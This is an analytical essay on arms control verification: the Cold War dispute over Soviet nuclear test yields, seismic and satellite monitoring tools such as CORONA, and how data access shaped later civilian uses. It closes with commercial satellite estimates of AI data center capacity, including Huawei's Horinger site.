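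Under this arrangement, the inspector decides what it needs and donor governments pay for it. ARPA, by contrast, bought seismographs to watch one country. The IAEA inspects the donors' friends as well as countries they distrust. Rivalry still plays some part, because the governments that pay for safeguards want to keep the bomb away from other countries, including some adversaries.

### From a handful of cases to 31 treaties

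Four cases can't settle the question, and someone who already knows how each one ended can easily choose examples to suit either side. The cases also differ in many ways besides rivalry. CFC-11 drifts across borders, while germs in a sealed tank don't. Argentina and Brazil had to satisfy only each other, while the biological weapons talks involved about 55 governments and required consensus. A fair test would compare the same technology with and without a rival, but there is no historical case that allows this comparison.

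A broader comparison at least avoids picking cases by hand. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a research center on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, held a two-day research event on its arms control data. In *Trust but Quantify*, one of the results, Wan and colleagues score the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

| Feature | Weight |
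|---|---|
| Number of verification mechanisms | 2.0 |
| Depth of access for inspectors | 2.0 |
| Whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them | 1.5 |
| How many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Whether inspectors are independent of the parties | lower |
| Provisions on national technical means | lower |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher for verification, on average, than those on low-risk weapons, but there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scores only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras, scores 36.47, above the average for high-risk weapons.

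The three highest scores belong to treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). Wan and colleagues attribute this to symmetry, since both sides had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them, whereas treaties with many members have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

This is probably the best statistical support for the rivalry view. But besides being between rivals, the three treaties each had only two parties and covered large, countable weapons, so the scores can't show which of these features mattered. The weights may also have affected the result, because giving less credit for independent inspectors favors treaties in which the parties inspect each other. The score describes only what a treaty allows, so it doesn't measure whether the instruments were any good or who developed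 them.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the same center, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. It found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all, not even a procedure for raising concerns. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Their category is broad enough to include the SALT agreements, under which each side only watched the other with its own satellites.

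Verification boomed in the 1990s, which is hard to explain if fear of a rival leads directly to it. The rivalry view can explain the boom only as a delayed effect, in which governments used tools from the Cold War once they were willing to let each other in. Wan and colleagues think verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides are very vulnerable. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, doubt that trust is necessary. They point out that the superpowers concluded SALT I during détente but negotiated the INF Treaty when relations were tense, and that governments often negotiate without believing the other side will comply.

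## Do rivals read their own instruments fairly? The dispute over Soviet test yields

In early 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, told Congress that a test ban would be much harder to police than the Geneva experts had thought. The experts had estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. Romney put the number at 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was apparent that the figure for those two countries was about zero.

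Romney made this mistake when he inferred from measurements what the Soviet Union could hide, so better seismographs alone would not have prevented it. American officials later misjudged the size of Soviet bombs for similar reasons. Rivalry had brought funding for sensitive instruments, but it also gave people in Washington reasons to prefer one interpretation of the data to another.

### How the estimate went wrong

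Richards and Zavales compare Romney's assumptions with later findings. He assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more worldwide, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He expected the Geneva network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but even a sparser modern network should reach 3 to 3.5. He also underestimated the size of the seismic waves a bomb would produce in Soviet rock. The formula he apparently used gives a 5 kt explosion a magnitude of about 4.4, but the same explosion at what became the main Soviet test site would have had a magnitude of nearly 5.0.

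That last error mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones. In 1962 American researchers estimated that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0, but only about 40 above 4.75. They had extrapolated their earlier figures, 600 and 100, from records made in 1932 and 1936.

All these errors made a test ban look harder to monitor, but that doesn't prove Romney slanted his testimony. Only two of the eight underground explosions in the Hardtack II series had produced enough seismic data to be useful. Seismologists also had not yet learned to identify bombs by comparing surface waves with body waves.

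However, American experts were slow to believe Soviet evidence. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirghizia and reported waves as strong as those from a 5 kt nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, the RAND physicist behind the decoupling theory, refused to accept this without confirming details. His request was reasonable, but the Soviet report was probably right, because Richards and Zavales would expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5.

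The Soviet delegation was selective too. In Geneva in 1959 it dismissed the Hardtack data because the Americans had not used the seismograph model the two sides had specified the year before. The Americans replied that their instruments had performed better. The Soviets had a stronger argument about which stations to count. They wanted to leave out stations about 1,000 to 2,000 km from an explosion, where signals are naturally weak, while the Americans averaged the readings from all stations. Including the weak signals lowered the explosions' estimated magnitudes, so more earthquakes appeared to be the same size.

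### From magnitude to kilotons

To estimate a yield from far away, a seismologist measures the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P-wave and divides it by the length of one cycle. The magnitude, m, is the base-ten logarithm of the result plus a correction for distance, averaged over many stations. A formula based on explosions of known size then converts m into the yield, Y, in kilotons. Richards and Zavales give these formulas for the main American and Soviet test sites:

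Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The same bomb produces a larger seismic magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, mainly because of differences in the mantle beneath each site. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the upper mantle below Nevada is hot, which weakens seismic waves as they pass through. The mantle below Kazakhstan weakens them much less.

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a 150 kt bomb, the largest that the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty allows. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada formula would calculate log Y as (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.67, and conclude that the yield was about 470 kt, roughly three times the limit, even though the test was lawful.

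The analyst can avoid this by first subtracting a correction from the magnitude. With these formulas, the right correction for a 150 kt test is about 0.4.

| Correction | Magnitude after correction | Yield from the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | about 470 kt |
| Half (0.2) | 5.88 | about 265 kt |
| Full (0.4) | 5.68 | 150 kt |

These figures illustrate the problem and are not the American government's estimates. The government kept its constants secret and applied a partial correction from 1977.

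American scientists had known about the problem long before then. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a 3 kt bomb, in a salt bed in New Mexico. Scientists expected weak signals, but Gnome's were stronger than those from a 5 kt test in Nevada. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kt for Longshot, an 80 kt explosion on an Alaskan island in 1965.

Geology could also have made a treaty very unequal. In 1960 Washington proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and Moscow accepted the threshold, though the two sides never agreed on the rest of the deal. American experts thought magnitude 4.75 corresponded to a yield of about 20 kt. By the later formulas, the threshold would have allowed tests of up to about 10 kt in Nevada but only 2.5 kt in eastern Kazakhstan.

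Soviet seismologists also had to account for American geology. Adushkin and An's *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site* describes three decades of observations from Borovoye, a station in Kazakhstan so well placed that it could detect Nevada tests of 2 to 5 kt. The Soviet seismologists too needed information from other stations to identify the rock around the bomb.

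### The charge of likely violations

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, and both countries began observing it in April 1976 without ratifying it. The Air Force center that monitored foreign tests soon reported Soviet explosions well over the treaty's 150 kt limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge.

In 1977 the center's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for geology. But they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure they would not underestimate the yield of a Soviet test. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the accusations that followed.

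The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objects to the correction, arguing that the Carter administration adopted it instead of challenging the Soviet Union, and so lowered estimates that had been around 300 kt. But the Longshot result was more than ten years old when Carter took office, so the correction had a scientific basis whatever his motives. The foundation also points out that analysts can compare tests at the same site very accurately. Such comparisons show which test was larger, but a mistake in converting magnitude to yield would still inflate every estimate.

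In January 1986, the CIA adopted a new method that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 percent. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*, reports that outside panels working for the Air Force and ARPA's successor, DARPA, had suggested changing the method. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, opposed the change, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests. Under the Nevada formula, a decrease of only about 0.08 in magnitude lowers the estimated yield by 20 percent.

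Even a perfect correction leaves some random error. The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a test at the 150 kt limit would fall between 75 and 300 kt, and about half would exceed the limit. According to Van der Vink and Paine, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kt with the best correction, but all were within the scatter expected if every test had been legal.

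Combining yield estimates from several kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the error. If Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). Three methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, would give a factor of about 1.5. The government never formally adopted combined estimates, so officials kept quoting the factor of two.

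Reagan's officials sometimes treated this uncertainty as evidence of cheating. Robert Barker of the Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 kt might have been 300 kt. But a 300 kt explosion had less than one chance in forty of measuring 150 kt or below, and about the same chance of measuring above 600 kt. A government could hardly plan a weapons program around those odds. In June 1988 William Burns, head of the US arms control agency, told Congress that a violation was likely, explaining that Washington could not verify beyond reasonable doubt that Moscow was complying.

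Many seismologists disagreed. Sykes (1987), in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, argued that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields and that the treaty was restraining Soviet warhead development. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed incorrect claims of cheating on a failure to allow properly for geology.

Arms Control Wonk's *Seismology, Schmeizology* (2007) names two seismologists, Ralph Alewine and Thomas Bache, who supported the charge of a violation, so the division was not simply between scientists and officials. Alewine later helped write the 1992 study that produced the formula for eastern Kazakhstan.

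### Who gained from each reading

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the institutions that judged whether a treaty could be verified also opposed further limits on testing. If the Soviet Union was already cheating on a 150 kt limit, few senators would support a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government welcomed time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques because it would delay such a ban.

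Supporters of a test ban had a reason to welcome low estimates. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine had also taken part in the dispute. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and van der Vink had directed a study of test monitoring for Congress. Their account of motives deserves more caution than their arithmetic, which anyone can check.

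The Air Force's reviewers had a motive to choose a small correction because they worried more about missing a violation than about raising a false alarm. According to Gordon, the CIA was under less pressure to please any one department because it served several agencies and, increasingly, Congress.

The treaty already included a way to settle the question. Once both countries had ratified it, they were to exchange the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, which would have let American scientists work out a formula for Soviet rock. But the Senate twice failed to approve the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, and the exchange did not happen until June 1988. Supporters of a complete ban share some responsibility for the delay, since Carter had withdrawn the treaty from the Senate to pursue one.

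### American seismographs near Semipalatinsk

In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), which van der Vink directed, says that the Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known yield to help calibrate the site. One explosion of only 10 tons showed up clearly on a seismograph 255 km away.

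Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, said in an interview that taking a Soviet recording of a Soviet nuclear test out of the country had previously been illegal (Zierler, 2022, *Paul Richards*). He credits his former thesis adviser, Charles Archambeau, with leading the project, and says the nearby stations allowed far better monitoring than distant ones. At first the stations had no nuclear tests to record, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987.

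A private group was able to start this work partly because the two governments had not. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, in Russia. Moscow accepted a few months later, but by then Washington had limited technology transfers after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and decided it could not supply the equipment. In 1987 members of Congress proposed twelve government stations, and the White House refused even though the Soviets seemed willing. That same year, Barker complained that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields. In April 1988 the US Geological Survey, a consortium of American universities and the Soviet Academy started a larger joint program, with plans for about twenty stations.

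### A cable crushed by the shock wave

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, starting at the point nearest the bomb. Instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, which shows how fast the shock wave is expanding. Analysts then estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

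CORRTEX, like a seismograph, records how the ground moves, and analysts have to convert that movement into a yield, although officials called it a direct measurement. An error of one meter in the distance to the bomb would change the estimate for a 150 kt test by about 50 kt. The estimate also depended on which data analysts used. For Piledriver, an American test of 62 kt in granite, data from a 4.5-millisecond period gave an average estimate of 110 kt, while data from a 3.7-millisecond period gave 60 kt. Analysts needed earlier tests in similar rock to know which period to choose.

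American and Soviet weapons specialists met in Geneva in 1987 to help resolve the verification dispute that was holding up ratification. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the two sides decided to compare their methods on two nuclear explosions, one in each country. Specialists from both sides took measurements at both sites in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment. The first explosion took place in Nevada in August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk on September 14.

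The Nevada results were awkward for American officials. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kt, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismographs, thousands of kilometers away, had put it at 140 kt. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and they may well have been right, since CORRTEX had a claimed uncertainty of about 30 percent. But they had been much less willing to allow for measurement error when judging Soviet tests.

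After the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX" (Reagan Library, 1988). The Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of 96 old explosions. A seismic array in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones, and its measurements agreed with those yields to within 30 percent. Four explosions are a small sample, but Ringdal (1989) also found that waves traveling through the Earth's crust to Norway could be used to estimate yields very accurately. He found differences even between the northeastern and southwestern parts of the Soviet test site.

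In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped accusing Moscow of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence had suggested some. The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules, and on September 25 the Senate unanimously approved ratification. The joint experiment helped end the deadlock, but warmer relations probably helped too. CORRTEX could not help police a complete ban, because using it requires knowing where the bomb is and drilling a hole beside it.

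The CIA changed its method of estimating Soviet yields four months before the NRDC signed its agreement with the Soviet Academy, so the correction began before the joint work. The joint work contributed more to settling the argument, because nobody in Washington could confirm a formula for Soviet rock without yields that only the Soviet Union could supply.

### What suspicion got right

The Geneva experts of 1958 deserved some of the criticism they received, since they had relied on a single underground explosion and on the direction of first motion. Suspicion of the inspection rules was also justified. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed that inspectors search only 200 square kilometers around an event's estimated location and ignore events deeper than 60 km. The following year, analysts misplaced the Gnome nuclear test so badly that its actual site would have been outside the search area.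 They also estimated its depth at 130 km, when it was about 350 meters. Gnome would therefore have escaped inspection under the Soviet rules.

Competition among American experts also corrected mistakes in the other direction. Air Force reviewers accepted that geology mattered, outside panels pressed for a better correction, and the CIA changed its method despite Perle's objections. None of this needed a Soviet partner, but it took about 20 years from Longshot to the CIA's decision, and the government kept accusing Moscow of likely violations afterward.

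The errors were also systematic. In *My publications post 1987, on seismological methods of explosion monitoring*, a set of notes on his own papers, Richards writes that the most pessimistic view of monitoring usually prevailed on the American side in the early talks. He also describes the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as "mishandled". Richards has long supported a complete test ban, but he worked in the US arms control agency under Reagan and Clinton.

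Similar disputes continued after the Cold War. On August 16, 1997, seismographs picked up a small earthquake in the Kara Sea, about 100 km from Russia's nuclear test site. In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, Richards and Kim (1997) judged that the technical systems had worked very well but that American agencies could have done better.

Scientists can raise questionable alarms too. In 2012 a researcher cited radioactive gases as evidence that North Korea might have carried out small nuclear tests in 2010. Richards and two colleagues used seismic data to dispute the claim, and Richards warned in State of the Planet (2012) that a false alarm "could start a war".

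Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security announced that Richards's 2026 seminar would draw partly on his essay *When Scientific Evidence is not Welcome*. The announcement also mentioned a new dispute. On February 6, 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, that did not comply with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Later that month, the seismologist Steven Gibbons examined the signal in public, and the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money followed his work. He noticed that another signal from a similar direction had arrived about ten seconds before the one that analysts had lined up with earthquake records. The analysts may therefore have compared different waves, but Gibbons had not yet published a conclusion.

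## Do secret monitoring tools reach safety uses? Satellites and seismic networks

Steven Gibbons could test the American charge against China because he had recordings. For most of the Cold War, outsiders could not see spy satellite photographs. The United States recovered its first satellite pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960 and released them in 1995. Its worldwide seismograph network began operating in 1961, and by 1967 a seismologist had used the network's records to settle a major argument about the ocean floor.

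The same government paid for both the satellites and the seismic network because it feared the same rival, so rivalry alone can't explain why other people could use one almost thirty years before the other.

### Counting Soviet missiles from orbit

The satellites belonged to a program called CORONA. They took pictures on film and dropped it to Earth in capsules, which aircraft caught near Hawaii. *CORONA*, from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, reports twelve failed missions before the first success, a test flight with no film on board. The next satellite, launched on August 18, 1960, brought back more film than the U-2 spy plane had produced in four years.

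The cameras' ground resolution improved from 40 feet (12 meters) in 1960 to 10 feet by 1963 and 5 feet by 1967, according to a collection of documents on the program (CIA, 1995). Ground resolution is roughly the size of the smallest detail an analyst can make out.

When CORONA began, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) could not confirm the location of any launch site outside the Soviet test range. It still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, based largely on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and a judgment of how much the analysts had probably missed. CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

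| Long-range launchers | June 1961 estimate | September 1961 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In 1961 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| In 1961, according to the US Air Force | at least 120 | about 50 |
| Forecast for mid-1963 | 150–300 | 75–125 |
| Forecast for mid-1963, according to the US Air Force | about 550 | about 250 |

By September the analysts had identified launch complexes by their resemblance to installations at the test range. They thought they had good coverage of more than half the territory where long-range missiles were most likely to be. Censors have removed most of the passages on the sources of the new evidence, so CORONA's exact share is uncertain, although the NRO credits CORONA's pictures with ending the idea of a missile gap. The Air Force cut its estimate by more than half, but it was still the highest. The Army and Navy had said in June that the Soviet Union had no more than a few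 launchers in the field, so the pictures also settled a dispute within the US government.

This revision came years before the best cameras flew, and it probably owed more to how much of the country analysts could see than to the sharpness of the images. Years of repeated coverage later helped with the harder job of showing that something was absent. In 1968 an intelligence report could state flatly that no new long-range missile complexes had appeared in the Soviet Union during the past year.

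The pictures also gave cause for concern because they supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within range of Western Europe.

### Bomber routes, a cease-fire and a treaty

The Strategic Air Command, which flew America's nuclear bombers, used CORONA for targeting. Its planners used the photographs to locate Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and choose routes in and out that avoided them. According to the CIA collection, CORONA eventually became almost the only source of data for American military maps. The September 1961 estimate described the Soviet launch sites as "soft", meaning that nothing protected them from a nearby explosion. Any photograph that let an analyst count these launchers also showed where to target them.

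The United States also used CORONA for some early verification work for other countries' benefit. In August 1970, the program's managers changed a satellite's orbit to photograph the Suez Canal area because Israel and Egypt had just agreed to a cease-fire and each was accusing the other of breaking it. The pictures gave American officials a baseline for judging what each side had moved.

The satellites got legal protection two years later, on May 26, 1972, one day after the last CORONA launch. In the SALT I agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment against them, according to the State Department's summary in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Blinding a spy satellite that was checking compliance, or deliberately hiding a missile from it, would now violate a treaty.

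Yet the agreements didn't give anyone else access to the pictures. The American government didn't admit that it used satellites for intelligence until 1978, when President Carter announced that they verified arms control treaties. By then it had relied on a treaty right to protect them for six years. This protection also wasn't a transfer to a new use, since the satellites were still watching the same rival for the same weapons.

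### How the pictures reached the public

While CORONA was still secret, an NRO paper listed declassifying it as a possible step, so that its pictures of countries outside the Soviet bloc could go to civilian programs that made economic sense. Some civilian agencies did use the pictures well before 1995, but only people with security clearances could see them. *The U.S. Geological Survey, the U.S. Department of Defense*, a history from the USGS, the American government's mapping and geology agency, covers their work with spy satellite images in the 1960s and 1970s. One such study, in the CIA collection, assessed how useful the photographs were for finding minerals.

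The public release took three years of argument after the Cold War ended. Ruffner (1996), who edited the document collection at the CIA, recounts the process in *Declassification's Great Leap Forward*. In 1992, CIA director Robert Gates set up a task force to consider releasing satellite images, partly because Senator Al Gore wanted them for environmental research. By early 1994, the task force had recommended releasing everything from CORONA and two smaller programs, and had found that this would not threaten national security.

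Other officials worried that the United States would have to admit it had photographed friendly countries, and its own territory, for decades, and that releasing old pictures would make it harder to refuse requests for newer ones. Then government lawyers decided that only the president could declassify a satellite system. Gore, by then vice president, got CORONA separated from a broader declassification order, and President Clinton signed the release on February 22, 1995. More than 800,000 photographs went to the National Archives and the Geological Survey over the next 18 months.

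CORONA had been obsolete since 1972, so at least the last 23 years of the delay had nothing to do with whether the cameras worked. The USGS offered the pictures for sale to the public, noting that they extended the record of land-surface changes back another decade. According to the NRO's *Climate Change Fact Sheet* (2021), they gave environmental researchers a baseline for the 1960s. That baseline is useful, but outside scientists could not use the pictures to study a flood or famine from 1965 until long after it was over.

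### Landsat and the 20-meter limit

Until 1995, the public record of the land surface from space began in 1972, when NASA launched the first satellite in its civilian Landsat program. The satellite's scanner recorded four bands of color, and each point in the image covered an area of ground about 80 meters across.

Secrecy limited later civilian uses of satellite imaging. An NRO paper from after the launch lists a 20-meter resolution limit on civilian space images and security procedures for any civilian use of sensors from the spy program. CORONA's first working camera had a resolution of 12 meters in 1960, so the limit kept civilian images coarser than those the government had already had for more than a decade. The historian James David, who has collected NASA's records on its secret work, also describes disputes between NASA and the military and intelligence agencies over access to classified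 information and the encryption of data originally meant for civilian use.

It is hard to say how much the resolution limit held NASA back. Landsat's first scanner was four times coarser than the limit allowed, so the limit didn't constrain that satellite, and NASA might have preferred wide, frequent coverage to fine detail anyway. If the limit had an effect, it would have been to keep NASA from proposing other satellites with finer resolution.

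Foreign competition weakened the case for such limits. In 1986 France launched SPOT 1 and began selling images with 10-meter resolution to customers around the world. The United States loosened its own rules in the early 1990s, and in 1999 an American company launched IKONOS, which sold images with a resolution of about one meter. This was slightly better than the best resolution CORONA had achieved before it closed 27 years earlier.

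The IAEA started using commercial images soon afterward to check declared nuclear sites and look for undeclared ones. A neutral body was now using satellite monitoring, though still for arms control. Disaster response is a clearer case of transfer to safety uses. Under an international charter that came into operation in 2000, space agencies provide images to rescue authorities after earthquakes, floods and other disasters. Rescuers want to know which roads and bridges are intact, and military analysts had been using satellite images to answer the same question for decades.

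### Flashes that were not bombs

Data from the Vela satellites, which were part of the same program as the Vela seismographs, took less time to be published. The United States launched the first pair in October 1963, days after that year's test ban treaty took effect. They carried detectors for the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a secret test in space would emit.

On July 2, 1967, Vela satellites recorded a flash of gamma rays with two separate peaks, which did not look like a nuclear explosion. Ray Klebesadel and Roy Olson, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found it in 1969 when they went through the old data. To learn where such flashes came from, they needed several satellites with good clocks. If two satellites are a distance *d* apart and a flash reaches one of them a time Δ*t* before the other, its direction makes an angle θ with the line between them, where

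cos θ = *c*Δ*t* / *d*

and *c* is the speed of light. For satellites 200,000 km apart, a delay of a third of a second gives an angle of about 60 degrees. That narrows the source to a ring on the sky, and more satellites narrow it further.

Klebesadel, Olson and their colleague Ian Strong published the discovery in June 1973, almost six years after the first detection. They reported sixteen bursts from 1969 to 1972 and ruled out the Earth and the Sun as sources. The early satellites couldn't time the flashes well enough to locate them, and better ones went up only in 1969 and 1970, although popular accounts often blame military secrecy for the delay. Astronomers now know that the bursts come from distant galaxies. The discovery was important for astronomy, but it protected nobody from harm, so it doesn't meet the test of transfer.

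### Seismograms anyone could order

The benefits of the worldwide seismograph network spread faster because the program copied the network's records for any scientist who asked. Lynn Sykes, an early user, disputed the U.S. government's estimates of the yields of Soviet nuclear tests twenty years later.

The mountain ridges along the ocean floor are broken into segments, each displaced sideways from the next. The obvious explanation was that faults had pulled a once continuous ridge apart, but in 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson proposed that new sea floor was spreading outward from each segment. If Wilson was right, the rock on either side of the fault connecting two segments should be sliding in the opposite direction from the one expected if the fault had pulled them apart.

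Sykes tested this by checking whether the ground at stations around the world had first moved up or down after earthquakes on these faults. The Geneva experts had wanted to use the same evidence to spot bombs, but it had worked poorly. It worked much better with larger earthquakes and matching instruments, and in 1967 Sykes published results that supported Wilson. The next year, he, Bryan Isacks and Jack Oliver used worldwide earthquake records to argue that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Plate tectonics is basic science, but it also explains why large earthquakes strike where they do, and people who map earthquake hazards depend on it.

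Seismic records that governments kept to themselves had no comparable effect. Soviet scientists began making digital recordings in 1966 at Borovoye, a station in Kazakhstan well placed to detect nuclear tests in Nevada. Western seismologists couldn't study those recordings until the 1990s.

The test ban treaty's International Monitoring System complicates the comparison, because countries designed it together and still restricted its data. Member governments received all the data, but other users had no automatic right to it. The system's stations recorded the earthquake off Sumatra that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 26, 2004, which killed more than 220,000 people, but there was no arrangement for sending their data directly to tsunami warning centers. The treaty's organization began doing so on a trial basis in 2005, and its members approved regular sharing in November 2006.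 Faster data would probably have saved few lives in 2004, since the Indian Ocean had no warning system to alert people on the beaches.

The treaty's air samplers also tracked radioactive material from the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, because a damaged reactor releases much of the same material as a bomb. A station about 200 km from the plant detected it first. Stations in eastern Russia detected traces on March 14 and stations on the American west coast two days later, and within about two weeks the material had spread around the Northern Hemisphere. Member governments could follow the spread as it happened, and the treaty organization started sharing the data with the IAEA and the World Health Organization about a week into the accident.

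### Openness or origin?

| Tool | Who built it | Who could use the data at first | Later use | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized seismographs | United States, to watch a rival | Any scientist | Evidence for plate tectonics | About 6 years from the first stations |
| CORONA | United States, to watch a rival | Officials with clearances | Public record of the land surface | 35 years from the first pictures |
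| Vela satellites | United States, to watch a rival | Government scientists | Discovery of gamma-ray bursts | 6 years from detection to publication |
| International Monitoring System | Treaty members together | Member governments | Tsunami warning | 10 years from the treaty |

Access to the data predicts these delays better than the tool's origin does. The seismographs and CORONA came out of the same rivalry within about a year of each other, but their records reached the public decades apart. The jointly built network took longer than the American seismographs to be put to its new use, and its rules changed only after a catastrophe.

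The comparison is rough because the delays are measured between different kinds of events, and part of the ten years was spent building stations, since the treaty network was far from complete in 2004. Openness may also depend on how much the data reveal, as Coe and Vaynman would expect. The United States lost little by sharing a recording of an earthquake in Chile, but a CORONA photograph would have shown Moscow how good the cameras were and which places interested Washington. If so, the decisive factor is what the data reveal rather than openness itself, and governments open the tools that give away little about them.

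That explanation is incomplete, because CORONA's pictures stayed secret for more than two decades after the cameras were obsolete. By then, the main obstacles to releasing them were legal caution and the fear of setting a precedent. Companies were already planning commercial satellites that would match CORONA when Clinton signed the order, which shows that a capability can spread without anyone opening the original archive.

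### Outsiders looking at AI data centers

Those companies now sell pictures far sharper than CORONA's. Prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and private researchers use the pictures to check claims by AI data center builders. In April 2025, the developer of a large site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that even the foundations were unfinished. In Memphis, photographs from a chartered airplane showed 35 gas turbines at a data center belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had permits for 15. Residents worried about exhaust fumes complained, and the company removed the extra turbines.

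The research group Epoch AI has applied the same approach to China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. They could not see any chips, so they counted cooling equipment. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and most large AI data centers release it through fans and towers on the roof or beside the building.

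Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the estimated cooling capacity of seven towers with two fans each was 210.5 megawatts (MW), close to the figure of about 212 MW implied by a permit document. But the group once mistook air-cooled condensers in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was impossible for its size. Epoch AI expects an estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time.

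Cottier and Bye found nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones at Horinger. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. The four remaining buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. In one image, vapor seemed to be rising from a tower. In another, the fans had colored ghosts, which appear when something moves while the satellite records each color in turn. From these and other signs, they judged that three of the buildings were running and that the fourth was due to start by December.

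The chip estimate relied more on sales records than on photographs. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the AI chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. That gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) says the operating buildings draw 170 MW for computing, or about 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the servers and networking. Together, the chips are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

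This is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the range would be about 12 percent, so the main finding would hold even if the estimate were far off. The searchers found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

A treaty inspector could not tell from this estimate whether Huawei was complying with a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, because its range extends well above and below the cap. The chip types are also inferred, much as the CIA's launcher count was in June 1961. If Huawei had put better chips in the same buildings, the roofs might look the same.

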